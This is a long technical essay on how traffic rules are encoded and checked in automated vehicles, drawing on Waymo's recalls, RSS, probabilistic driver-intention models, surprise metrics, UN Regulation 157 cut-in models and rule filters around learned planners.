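Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

One Waymo recall covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The recall documents list 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. California had already barred the cars from its freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. An earlier recall the same year addressed similar behaviour after multiple incidents in which, according to CBS News, robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones.

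The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

Neither recall has a published technical cause, but in both cases the cars had to follow an instruction that overrides permanent signs and does not appear on an ordinary map. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the UK Highway Code, in which people directing traffic override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override the everyday rules. Their program does not model this hierarchy. Putting "obey the officer" at the top of a list of rules would still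 leave open how long an instruction lasts once the car can no longer see the person who gave it.

Waymo's general defence is that its technology does better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduces injury crashes. Rivers cites its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Even if Waymo is right about that, it could still have a problem with school buses, because a crash rate averages over all driving and stopped school buses make up a tiny part of it. The comparison with human drivers matters when judging how serious the violations are, since many people also drive past stopped school buses.

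### Why no alarm sounds

A car usually gets a good robustness score in situations that the rules do not cover, because most rules, like the German stop-sign rule, have an "if this, then that" form and count as satisfied whenever the "if" part is false.

A rule might require a car to leave its lane if there is a lane-closure sign within 100 metres ahead. The robustness of an if-then rule is the larger of two margins: how far the "if" part is from being true, and how well the car satisfies the "then" part. If the wind has blown the sign over and the nearest closure sign the car knows about is 5 kilometres away, the "if" part is 4,900 metres from being true. The rule therefore scores +4,900 as the car drives into the roadworks, and somebody reading the log would think the moment was particularly safe.

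Similarly, Collenette and colleagues' program returns a rule only if the car has supplied every fact that the rule's conditions require. If one is missing, the program omits the rule without warning. In their example, a car that has left its fog lights on after the fog has cleared is told to turn them off, be considerate, drive with care and attention, and not drive dangerously. The last three presumably apply everywhere, so in a situation that nobody foresaw, the program would return only these general duties, which are the hardest for software to act on.

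Hasuo's stricter formal definition of compliance requires that, at every moment, either the safety condition of some RSS rule is true or the car is carrying out a proper response. A moment that no rule covers would count as a failure, which a safety engineer would want to know about. But a complete list of rules is a long way off, so for practical use he suggests applying the existing rules and leaving all other situations to the car's main controller. The monitor has nothing to check in those situations.

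An engineer could add a third verdict, "no rule applies", to pass and fail. This would take little work and would expose many gaps in the rules. It would not have helped in San Francisco, where the software selected a response that matched its mistaken classification of the event.

### Fitting the parameters to data

Measurements of real driving can help set a limit that is in doubt. Hasuo takes his example values for RSS from a 2020 paper by Xu, Wang and Wu, which calibrates the model for car-following using recordings of everyday driving. He would also like more detailed rules that distinguish between urban, rural and motorway traffic, between countries and between driving cultures.

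Recorded gaps do not show how hard a car can brake, so calibrating that limit requires recordings of braking. An automated car can collect these itself, because it measures its deceleration every time it stops. However, gentle stops provide only a lower bound. A morning of braking at 3 m/s² shows that the road allows at least 3 m/s², but not whether it allows 6 m/s².

When a single value is in doubt, the engineer can use a distribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car will manage 6 m/s² on 90% of occasions, 4 on 8% and 2 on the remaining 2%, when there is ice:

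| Ego vehicle's braking | Probability | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 90% | 36.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8% | 56.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2% | 117 m |

The probability-weighted average of these gaps is 39.6 metres, but a car that kept that distance would be too close 10% of the time. It needs 56.5 metres to be far enough back 95% of the time, and 117 metres for 99%. Keeping 117 metres all year because of ice would be absurd, so the distribution has to change with the context. If the temperature is 25°C, the engineer can drop the last row of the table, and 56.5 metres is then enough for every remaining case.

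Ice also affects the car in front, but the table still uses 8 m/s² for that car's braking. If the whole road is icy and neither car can brake at more than 2 m/s², the front car takes 100 metres to stop and the minimum gap is only 42 metres. The 117-metre gap is correct if only the ego vehicle is on ice. A program that samples the two braking figures independently will exaggerate the danger on a uniformly icy road, because both figures depend on the same surface.

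Distributions answer the 2014 survey's complaint as far as limits are concerned. They let an explicit rule represent uncertainty about its parameters, and the arithmetic is no harder than for a noisy sensor. But a distribution covers only the possibilities that somebody listed. The table has no row for a diesel spill, and no distribution over braking figures could have revealed the person beneath the Cruise car.

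### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Another approach is to detect when the current situation is unlike those the rules were written or tested for. For perception, Hasuo mentions proposals to use a neural network's confidence scores or to look for disagreements between different types of sensor. Both respond to strange inputs, but a rule system also needs to recognise strange situations, in which every object may look ordinary.

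A simple detector could use the scene tags described earlier. Jian and colleagues' driving scenarios contain only 896 distinct combinations of tags, so a car could flag any scene whose combination is not on that list. Most flagged scenes would be harmless. For example, a tram stop next to a T-junction in fog may be a new combination without needing a new rule. Flagging fewer scenes would mean ignoring some new combinations, perhaps including one that does need a new rule. The detector would also miss anything that has no tag, such as a person under the car.

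Familiar situations are a worse problem for this method. Stopped school buses are common in American cities, and the rule about them is in every driver's handbook, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes would probably have missed most of Waymo's school bus incidents.

A car must also respond sensibly when it is uncertain. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the fix. A Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

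The car behaved almost ideally until it received the answer. It stopped and requested help when a person might have guessed, and the mistake came from the human whose job was to resolve the doubt. If the car had waited until the stop arms retracted, it would not have needed help, but this rule would sometimes leave it standing behind a bus whose lights were stuck on. Standing still is a good default at a school bus but can be the most dangerous choice on a freeway, so even the fallback needs rules that depend on context.

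### Keeping the car out, and rewriting the rules

If the rules are unreliable in some context, the operator can keep the vehicle out of it. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive. Waymo has narrowed its domain several times, most drastically by stopping freeway driving while it works on how its cars handle closed lanes. According to NHTSA, it had restricted freeway driving as an interim measure after the earlier construction-zone recall, and the later incidents show that its cars were back on freeways by October.

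Restriction is quick and needs no understanding of the fault, but every passenger loses freeway trips because of a few closed lanes. It works best for contexts the operator can identify in advance, such as a type of road or, as in Austin's request about school hours, a time of day. Floods are harder to identify in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo car on a faster road might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it could not safely cross. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Both steps depend on forecasting where the water will be, so they would not help with a burst water main on a sunny day.

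The lasting remedy is to revise the rules. The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides a framework for this work. It covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as their designers intended, because the specification is inadequate or a component such as a camera has limits. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed program.

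ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for them after the vehicles are on the road. The school bus problem was an unknown hazard in early September 2025 and a known one by the end of October, when Waymo's engineers had found the behaviour and developed a change. The standard provides a process but no driving rules, and it cannot guarantee that developers will find a gap before a vehicle encounters it.

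It takes many encounters to show that a revision has worked. If a fleet meets n stopped school buses without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that met 500 stopped buses a week would need 60 weeks of term time. The count starts again when the software changes, as it does when proving safety by mileage, even if the change seems unrelated to buses. The August 2025 release, for example, caused the problem by altering predictions rather than the features for priority vehicles.

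## Rules inside a probabilistic model of driver intention

Even with better rules, a monitor cannot observe what another driver is about to do. When a car slows down on a side road, its position and speed fit both stopping at the give-way line and rolling across it for a while. In two Inria reports from 2012 and 2013, Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán answered the objection that rule-based systems ignore uncertainty by using traffic rules within a probabilistic model. The model estimates each driver's *intended manoeuvre* (what the driver is about to do) and *expected manoeuvre* (what the rules and the situation require). The risk is the probability that the two conflict.

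### Two hidden manoeuvres

The 2013 version describes every vehicle near a junction in four layers and updates them at each time step:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Expected manoeuvre | Go or stop, according to the rules |
| Intended manoeuvre | Go or stop, and a course through the junction |
| Physical state | True position, heading and speed |
| Measurements | Noisy readings of position, heading and speed |

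The program receives only the measurements and has to infer the rest. A digital map supplies the possible courses, one for each permitted manoeuvre. "Go" means the driver slows only for the shape of the road, such as a bend. "Stop" means the driver also slows enough to be able to stop at the junction.

In the layered model, the positions, speeds and courses of all the vehicles determine what a driver should do, which influences what the driver intends, which influences how the car moves. In the 2012 version, Lefèvre and colleagues instead assumed that drivers kept their intention from one step to the next with probability 0.9, whatever the rules required.

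At a give-way line, the program works out the expected manoeuvre in four steps:

1. It assumes that the car on the side road holds its speed, and calculates when it will reach the junction.
2. It does the same for every vehicle with right of way.
3. It finds the shortest time between the side-road car's arrival and the later arrival of a vehicle with priority.
4. It looks up that gap in a gap-acceptance model, a statistical description of the gaps that real drivers take, which gives the probability that the gap is too short.

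The program uses one gap-acceptance model for merging and another for left turns across oncoming traffic. At a stop sign, the probability that the driver should stop is 1 until the car reaches the junction, and after that it depends on the gap. In the third step, the published formula counts only priority vehicles that arrive at the same time or later, so it leaves out a priority car due a tenth of a second earlier, even though the two cars would very nearly collide.

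The driver's intention then depends on the previous intention and the current expectation:

| Previous intention | Driver should now | Probability that the driver now intends to go |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 0.9 |
| Go | Stop | 0.5 |
| Stop | Go | 0.5 |
| Stop | Stop | 0.1 |

In the model by Lefèvre and colleagues, a driver whose intention already matches the rules keeps it with a probability of 0.9. If the intention conflicts with the rules, the model treats the driver as equally likely to keep it or change it. They chose 0.9 because they assumed that drivers will probably comply, and they acknowledge that the value should ideally come from data.

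The program predicts the driver's speed from the intention, using typical speed profiles for junctions that it adapts to the speed limit and the curve of the road. It also accounts for how fast the driver was already going, so that a sporty driver who brakes late does not automatically look like one who will not stop.

### One update with numbers

Suppose a car on the side road is 16 metres from the give-way line and travelling at 8 m/s, so it will arrive in two seconds. A car with priority is 75 metres away at 15 m/s and will arrive in five. The gap is three seconds, and the gap-acceptance model gives a 95% probability that this is too short. The side-road driver's intention has been unclear so far, so the previous estimate is 50% "go" and 50% "stop". The figures in this example are invented, except for the 0.9 and the 0.5 from the table above.

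An exact calculation would be intractable for the full model, so the program uses a particle filter with 400 particles, each of which is a complete guess about both vehicles. It moves every particle forward at random according to the model's probabilities. On average, the share of particles in which the driver should stop but intends to go is 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.285, or 114 of the 400.

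Next comes a measurement. A driver who means to stop in 16 metres has to brake at 2 m/s² and will be doing 7.8 m/s a tenth of a second later, while one who means to go will still be doing 8. The reading is 7.95 m/s. If the combined error of prediction and sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, this reading is 2.7 times as likely from a driver who means to go. The program weights each particle by how well it fits:

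| Driver intends to | Driver should | Particles before the reading | Weight of each | Share after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Stop | 114 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Stop | Stop | 266 | 0.32 | 43% |
| Go | Go | 14 | 0.88 | 6% |
| Stop | Go | 6 | 0.32 | 1% |

The top row gives the risk, which a single reading has raised from 28.5% to 50%. A reading of 7.85 m/s would have lowered it to 13%. The system warns the drivers when the risk is above 30%, so it would warn them in the first case but not the second.

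Data uncertainty now affects the estimated risk directly. If the standard deviation were 0.5 m/s instead of 0.1, the reading of 7.95 m/s would barely favour one intention over the other, and the risk would rise only to 29%. The program would have to wait for more readings before raising the alarm. A fixed speed threshold would not account for this difference in sensor accuracy.

The particles also add randomness. With 400 independent particles of equal weight, an estimate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so estimates from two runs on the same data can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

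### Tests with scripted drivers

Lefèvre and colleagues tested the 2013 model in simulation on seven collision scenarios at a junction with stop signs on the minor road. In some, a car ran the stop sign. In others, it stopped and then pulled out in front of a car with priority, or turned left across its path. These scenarios cover 70% of the accident types at European junctions. By varying the speeds and timing, the researchers produced 240 collisions. They also simulated 240 safe cases, in which the two cars passed the crossing point of their paths at least three seconds apart.

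With the threshold at 0.3, the system flagged all 240 collisions and none of the safe cases. It detected every collision at least 0.6 seconds ahead and 80% of them at least two seconds ahead. Detection came about a second earlier, on average, for cars that ran the stop sign than for cars that stopped and then pulled out, because a driver who isn't going to stop doesn't slow down. The latest detections were all for left turns across oncoming traffic, which drivers make in many different ways because no line marks where they should wait.

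How much those seconds are worth depends on who acts on them. In the 2012 report, Lefèvre and colleagues estimated this for 320 simulated collisions, using an earlier version of the model. They assumed braking at 7 m/s², 0.4 seconds for the equipment to respond and another 1.4 seconds for a driver to react to a warning. They counted a collision as avoidable if the system detected it earlier than the time the car needed to come to a complete stop:

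| Action | Collisions avoided when a car ran the stop sign | Collisions avoided when a car stopped, then pulled out |
|---|---|---|
| Brake the offending car automatically | 88.4% | 98.2% |
| Warn the offending driver | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Brake the priority car automatically | 75.2% | 30.3% |
| Warn the priority driver | 20.7% | 3.0% |

The offending car is usually slower, which makes it easier to stop. Unfortunately, if only the other car has a warning system, its driver is limited to the least effective action.

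The last two rows are too pessimistic, however, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. At 50 km/h, a priority car needs 2.4 seconds to stop, including the equipment's delay, but it would stop short of the crossing point even if the system detected the danger only 1.4 seconds before the projected impact.

The researchers then ran field trials at a T-junction with a give-way line. Two cars reported their positions and speeds to each other by radio ten times a second, and six drivers took turns in each car. The drivers without priority had to make a manoeuvre they felt was dangerous in 90 runs and one they felt was safe in 20. The system gave no false alarms, and in all 90 dangerous runs the warning came early enough for a driver to brake and avoid a crash.

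This looks far better than the 3% in the table. However, according to the 2012 report, the drivers with priority had to stay below 40 km/h and, unlike ordinary drivers, were expecting a warning and ready to brake as soon as they heard it.

The simulated cases also included only crashes and comfortable three-second separations. They left out near misses, such as a driver who pulls out and misses the other car by one second because it brakes, and these cases are supposed to distinguish this view of risk from collision prediction. In 2012 the researchers set the threshold to the lowest value that gave no false alarms on the test data, so the absence of false alarms was guaranteed. In 2013 they chose 0.3 after analysing precision and recall, and used it in every experiment.

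Even without that concern, 240 safe cases are not many. If a system gives no false alarms in 240 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.25% (at 95% confidence). A driver who meets 20 such junctions a day could then get a false alarm every four days on average. The field trials included only 20 safe runs, so the true rate there could be as high as 14%.

The tests also avoided most of the perception problems that a camera or lidar would bring. Both cars transmitted their positions, so the system could not miss one or mistake it for a pedestrian. It had a correct map and only two vehicles to consider. The model can in principle handle any number of vehicles, but the published tests did not include dense traffic.

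### Surprise as a measure of danger

The gap-acceptance models cover a few decisions at one kind of location. Engineers would need different models for overtaking, motorway merging or a cyclist passing a parked van. A neural network trained on recorded traffic can predict what road users will do in all of these situations, and the system can then measure how improbable a road user's actual behaviour is.

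Much of this work comes from Waymo, and it began with the question of how quickly an attentive human driver would respond, which a company has to know to compare its cars with one. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, object to the usual practice of assigning fixed response times, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event. They cite a meta-analysis in which average response times to a braking car ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds between studies, and how closely the drivers were following explained 88% of the variance.

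It is also often unclear when a driver's response time should start. In one example from Engström and colleagues, a driver on a main road sees a car approaching on a side road at constant speed. The car should yield but never does. It was visible all along, so it makes no sense to measure the response time from when it came into view. Engström and colleagues measure it from when the evidence begins to contradict the driver's belief that the other car will yield. The driver brakes or swerves once that belief has shifted far enough. In a simple version of this model, people annotate the moment of surprise by following written rules. The researchers fitted this version to crashes and near crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings.

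The expectation in this example resembles the expected manoeuvre in Lefèvre's model, but it belongs to the other driver and need not come from the law. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) automated the judgement using a neural network that takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements, and predicts a probability distribution over each vehicle's future positions.

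The simplest measure of surprise is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Take a car on a motorway with its turn signal on, and suppose that the model gives these probabilities:

| What the driver does | Probability | Surprisal | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lane | 55% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Stays in lane (forgot the signal) | 44% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
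| Brakes hard | 1% | 4.61 | 4.01 |

Surprisal is above zero even when the most likely outcome happens, although that outcome surprises nobody. It also depends on how finely the engineer divides the road. If each stretch of road is half as long, each has about half the probability, and every surprisal rises by about 0.69 although the traffic is the same. The Waymo researchers therefore propose Residual Information, the logarithm of the ratio of the most likely outcome's probability to the actual outcome's probability. It is zero when the most likely outcome happens and does not depend on the size of the divisions.

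Both measures respond only once a car is somewhere unexpected. Other measures compare an old prediction with a new one for the same future moment, so they can respond to hard braking before the car's position has changed much. The standard one, Bayesian surprise, measures any difference between the two predictions, including the harmless case where the new one is only more precise. The Waymo researchers' alternative, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that were improbable before and have become more likely. In the motorway example, it should stay at or near zero whether or not the driver changes lane, and rise if the driver brakes hard.

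Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated these measures on two events recorded by Waymo cars, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Two events are enough to show that the calculation works, but not to estimate how often it would be wrong. The researchers also leave open how to decide which surprises matter. For example, an unexpected stop on a parallel road is irrelevant. They suggest requiring both surprise and closeness before calling an event a conflict, which would exclude a cyclist who deliberately passes close behind a moving car.

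A larger test came in 2026, in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Mao (2026), in *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, looked for risky cut-ins in highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The comparison was with a very simple rule, that a cut-in is risky if it leaves the following driver less than three seconds behind. Average precision summarises how well a score separates events that a person labelled risky from the others, with 1 as a perfect result:

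| Score | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Time gap after the cut-in | 0.982 |
| Antithesis | 0.949 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.912 |
| Residual Information | 0.781 |

The time-gap rule and the surprise method both detected 941 of the 1,225 events found by at least one of them. The rule alone detected 275, and the surprise method alone detected the other nine, each of which left a gap of more than three seconds.

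The time gap's result is weaker than it looks, because the labelling also used three seconds as its boundary. One event counts as critical with a gap of 2.7 seconds, which many drivers would consider generous. The surprise measures were also at a disadvantage, because Mao used a model in which every vehicle holds its speed and direction. Under that model any lane change is unexpected, however clearly the driver signalled. Waymo's network might do better, but the thesis did not test it. The comparison does show that surprise does not measure urgency, since a driver can move into the next lane unexpectedly and still leave plenty of room.

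Other work uses surprise to choose what people or slower software should look at. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, search recorded driving for scenes worth testing on. They alter one vehicle's behaviour, run the prediction again, and measure how far the predicted paths of the other vehicles shift. If a lead car's behaviour would make no difference to anyone else, the scene has little potential for surprise. Their best version had a correlation above 0.82 with a model of human preferences trained on people's choices between pairs of scenes. *Zoom In, Reason Out* (2026) applies Bayesian surprise to motorway surveillance video. The system compares each vehicle's motion with what is normal in that context. When the difference is too large, it records which pattern of movement caused it, which is more useful to an operator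 than a score alone.

Surprise also gives little indication of what a driver should do next. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with a driving-simulator study of how people choose and carry out evasive manoeuvres. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* presents a single model meant to cover the choice, timing and execution of a response.

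The network takes stop lines and traffic lights as inputs, but it learns what drivers usually do at them rather than what the law requires. A common fault, such as rolling through a stop sign, therefore has low surprisal. Lefèvre's model has this weakness only in part, because it takes the right of way from the rules and only the size of an acceptable gap from driver behaviour.

### Graded rules for cut-ins

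Engineers can also soften a rule without estimating anyone's intention. They replace the line between safe and unsafe with a gradual transition, and make the response stronger as the situation becomes less safe. The best-developed example, which covers cut-ins, is now part of international law.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains ready to take over, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130. No system can avoid every crash, so the regulation has to define which crashes a system must avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares four ways to do this.

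One is a formula in the regulation. If a slower vehicle cuts in and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This allows the system 0.35 seconds to respond before it brakes at 6 m/s². With a speed difference of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. At that distance, the car would match the other's speed just as the bumpers touched.

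The regulation also describes a "competent and careful" human driver, which it simulates as taking 0.75 seconds to react, easing off the accelerator during that time, and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 7.59 m/s². The simulated driver makes an emergency stop only if the time to collision is below two seconds. At the same speed difference, it needs about 16 metres to avoid a collision. If the cut-in happened at 14 metres and both reaction times were measured from the same moment, the careful driver would crash, but the formula would still require the automated car to avoid the collision.

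The other two models are RSS and a fuzzy safety model that Mattas and colleagues designed. Fuzzy logic allows a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" to be partly true, with a grade between 0 and 1. In the fuzzy safety model, a gap is completely safe if the following driver could react in 0.75 seconds, brake comfortably at 4 m/s² and still stop in time behind a car that brakes at 7 m/s². It is completely unsafe if even braking at 6 m/s² would not be enough. Between these limits, the grade rises linearly as the gap shrinks. The model brakes at 4 m/s² times this grade, and a second, similar grade raises the braking towards 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

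With two cars at 20 m/s and a two-metre reserve at standstill, the gap is completely safe above 40.4 metres and completely unsafe below 21.8:

| Gap | RSS limit of 56.5 m | Fuzzy grade | Fuzzy model's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Met | 0 | None |
| 45 m | Broken | 0 | None |
| 36 m | Broken | 0.24 | 0.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | Broken | 0.56 | 2.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | Broken | 1 | 4 m/s² |

The grade covers the range between the two limits that German lawyers and engineers set, one for definite compliance and the other for definite violation. A grade of 0.24 at 36 metres means that the gap is closer to safe than to dangerous. It is not a probability and was not derived from crash counts at that distance.

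The models differ most in when they act. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s moves into its lane:

| Model | Gap at which braking starts | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 formula | 11.8 m | 6 m/s² |
| Competent and careful driver | 20 m | Up to 7.59 m/s² |
| Fuzzy safety model | About 110 m | Gentle at first, up to 6 m/s² |
| RSS, with the parameters used so far | 134 m | At least 4 m/s² |

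These distances do not account for sideways movement. Each model has its own test for when a cut-in has begun, and the fuzzy model brakes only if the other car is ahead, is moving towards the ego vehicle's lane and meets two further conditions.

Mattas and colleagues tested the four models against human driving in the highD recordings. They concluded that the regulation's existing requirements sometimes do not account for a driver's ability to prevent an accident by driving defensively, while the fuzzy model reproduces this ability by braking mildly and early. The fuzzy model is their own, but the table makes their conclusion plausible, since a driver who does nothing until two seconds before impact is competent but not very careful. The regulation has since added the fuzzy model alongside its original simulated driver. Both can only brake, whereas a real driver might steer away, and neither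 behaves much like real drivers in critical situations.

Later comparisons do not all agree. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) describes the competent and careful driver as highly cautious, braking early even when the speeds are similar. This is hard to reconcile with the two-second condition, which at a speed difference of 2 m/s rules out emergency braking until the gap is below four metres. The discrepancy may come from how the software implements the model or from which cut-ins the researchers simulated. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the same four models to show that the effect of the parameters chosen to describe a test scenario depends on the system under test.

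The grading can also disappear. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which fully specifies the fuzzy model, notes that the safe and unsafe distances coincide when the following car would already be the slower of the two after its reaction time. The grade then jumps from 0 to 1, as it would under an ordinary rule.

### The probabilities are uncertain too

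A fuzzy grade depends on the 4 and 6 m/s² in its definition, so an engineer who is unsure about a braking limit will be unsure about both figures. Probabilistic models have more such figures, and small changes to them can determine whether an alarm sounds.

The model assumes a probability of 0.9 that a driver who intends the right thing still does at the next update, and changing this value can change whether the system sounds an alarm. If a driver certainly should stop and the measurements reveal nothing, the estimated probability that the driver intends to go settles at 17% after repeated updates. With 0.99 in place of 0.9, it settles at 2%. The speed reading from the example, which favoured "go" by 2.7 to 1, raises these figures to 35% and 5%, so with a threshold of 30% only the system using 0.9 sounds an alarm. A survey of how many drivers obey stop signs would not give the right value,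 because the 0.9 applies to each update and there are ten updates a second. Doubling the update rate without changing the table would model drivers who change their minds twice as fast.

The gap-acceptance curve matters just as much. The National Academies and Li and colleagues disagree about the gap that half of drivers accept, with 7.5 seconds in one source and 6.2 in the other. Suppose that acceptable gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that a driver is plainly pulling out into a gap of seven seconds:

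| Gap that half of drivers accept | Probability that seven seconds is too short | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 s | 63% | 49% |
| 6.2 s | 30% | 19% |

The system sounds the alarm with the first curve but not the second. A fixed limit would have had the same problem with this gap. The probabilistic model represents variation among drivers but not uncertainty about which group of drivers it should describe.

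An engineer can include that doubt by giving half of the particles one curve and half the other. The risk is then 32%, just above the threshold. This is better than choosing only one curve, but somebody still has to decide that the two deserve equal weight.

The method also works only for alternatives that someone has anticipated. Lefèvre's model takes its courses from the permitted manoeuvres on the map, so no particle can represent a driver who makes an illegal U-turn. The program would divide the probability among the legal courses that fit least badly, and adding particles would not help. Uber's software had a similar gap in Tempe, where it could not predict that an object it had not classified as a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk.

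A neural network that predicts positions is not restricted to a list of courses, but its predictions can be overconfident. If a car ends up two metres from the most likely position, and the predicted positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, the Residual Information is 2. If the standard deviation is half a metre instead, it is 8. A developer can check for overconfidence by counting how often cars end up outside the region to which the network assigns 95% of the probability. This takes plenty of recorded driving of the relevant kind, and there may be hardly any recordings of an ambulance coming the wrong way down a one-way street.

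## Rule checks around learned driving systems

Neural networks now choose the ego vehicle's path as well as predicting what other road users will do. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into a planned trajectory or directly into steering and braking commands, so no specific line of code makes the vehicle give way. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper on such systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes vehicle regulation documents, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is hard to see why the network made a decision, to reproduce it, or to find the root cause of an accident.

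Many developers combine learned driving networks with explicit rules. A rule filter checks each trajectory before the car follows it, and a fallback controller takes over when no trajectory passes. Rules can also provide a training signal for the network or score its driving in tests. Nvidia, for example, describes its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network with a conventional safety stack running in parallel to set limits on it.

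### One trajectory through a filter

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on a motorway, 70 metres behind a lorry doing 15 m/s. A faster car, at 25 m/s, is approaching in the left lane, 40 metres behind the ego vehicle. The network proposes three trajectories in order of preference, and the filter checks each against the RSS minimum gap, with the parameters used so far:

| Proposed trajectory | Smallest margin | Verdict |
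|---|---|---|
| Move into the left lane at 20 m/s | −52 m, to the car behind | Rejected |
| Stay in lane at 20 m/s | −2 m after one second, then worse | Rejected |
| Stay in lane and slow to 15 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | +3 m, to the lorry | Accepted |

The car slows down and follows the lorry. This adds about 17 seconds to the journey for every kilometre behind it, but the braking is gentle and nobody needs to know that the filter intervened.

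Then another car, also doing 15 m/s, cuts in 15 metres ahead. The minimum gap at this speed is 38 metres, so every trajectory the network could propose starts with a violation. A filter that requires a sufficient gap at every moment would reject them all, including the ones that put things right:

| Trajectory | Time until the gap is long enough | Speed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s | Never | 15 m/s |
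| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2.0 s | 11 m/s |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 1.1 s | 10.6 m/s |

A usable filter therefore needs recovery rules as well as limits, and the choice of recovery rule can change which trajectories it accepts. The German cut-in exception would accept both braking trajectories, because each restores the gap within three seconds. RSS would reject the gentler one, because the gap is still too short when the one-second response time ends and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder from then on.

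Sometimes the recovery rules fail too, for example when the only way past a broken-down vehicle crosses a solid line. The filter then needs a ranking of the rules, or a separate planner that looks for the smallest violation, as Halder and colleagues describe. Without either, the fallback controller takes over.

A fallback controller needs a plan ready before anything goes wrong. A common design accepts a new trajectory only if the car could still come to a safe stop at the end of it, and stores that stopping manoeuvre. If no new trajectory passes this check in the next cycle, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, covers the related case where the person responsible for taking over does not do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim for a safe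 stop at the roadside, but it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A controller that can do this is harder to build than one that only brakes, but it avoids leaving a stationary car in a motorway lane.

Wrong rejections are tolerable only if the fallback is rarely used. If a planner makes ten plans a second and the filter wrongly rejects one in a thousand, a wrong rejection occurs every 100 seconds on average. Passengers would not accept an emergency stop each time.

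### Checking a language model's choices

*SanDRA* applies this arrangement to a language model. The model receives a text description of the scene, including the road type, the weather and each nearby vehicle's position and speed. It returns a ranked list of manoeuvre pairs, such as "stop" combined with "follow the lane". The researchers do not trust the list, because language models hallucinate and have little knowledge of how a car moves. Most earlier systems checked such a model with a few hard-coded rules, a second language model or a measure such as time-to-collision, and some had no check.

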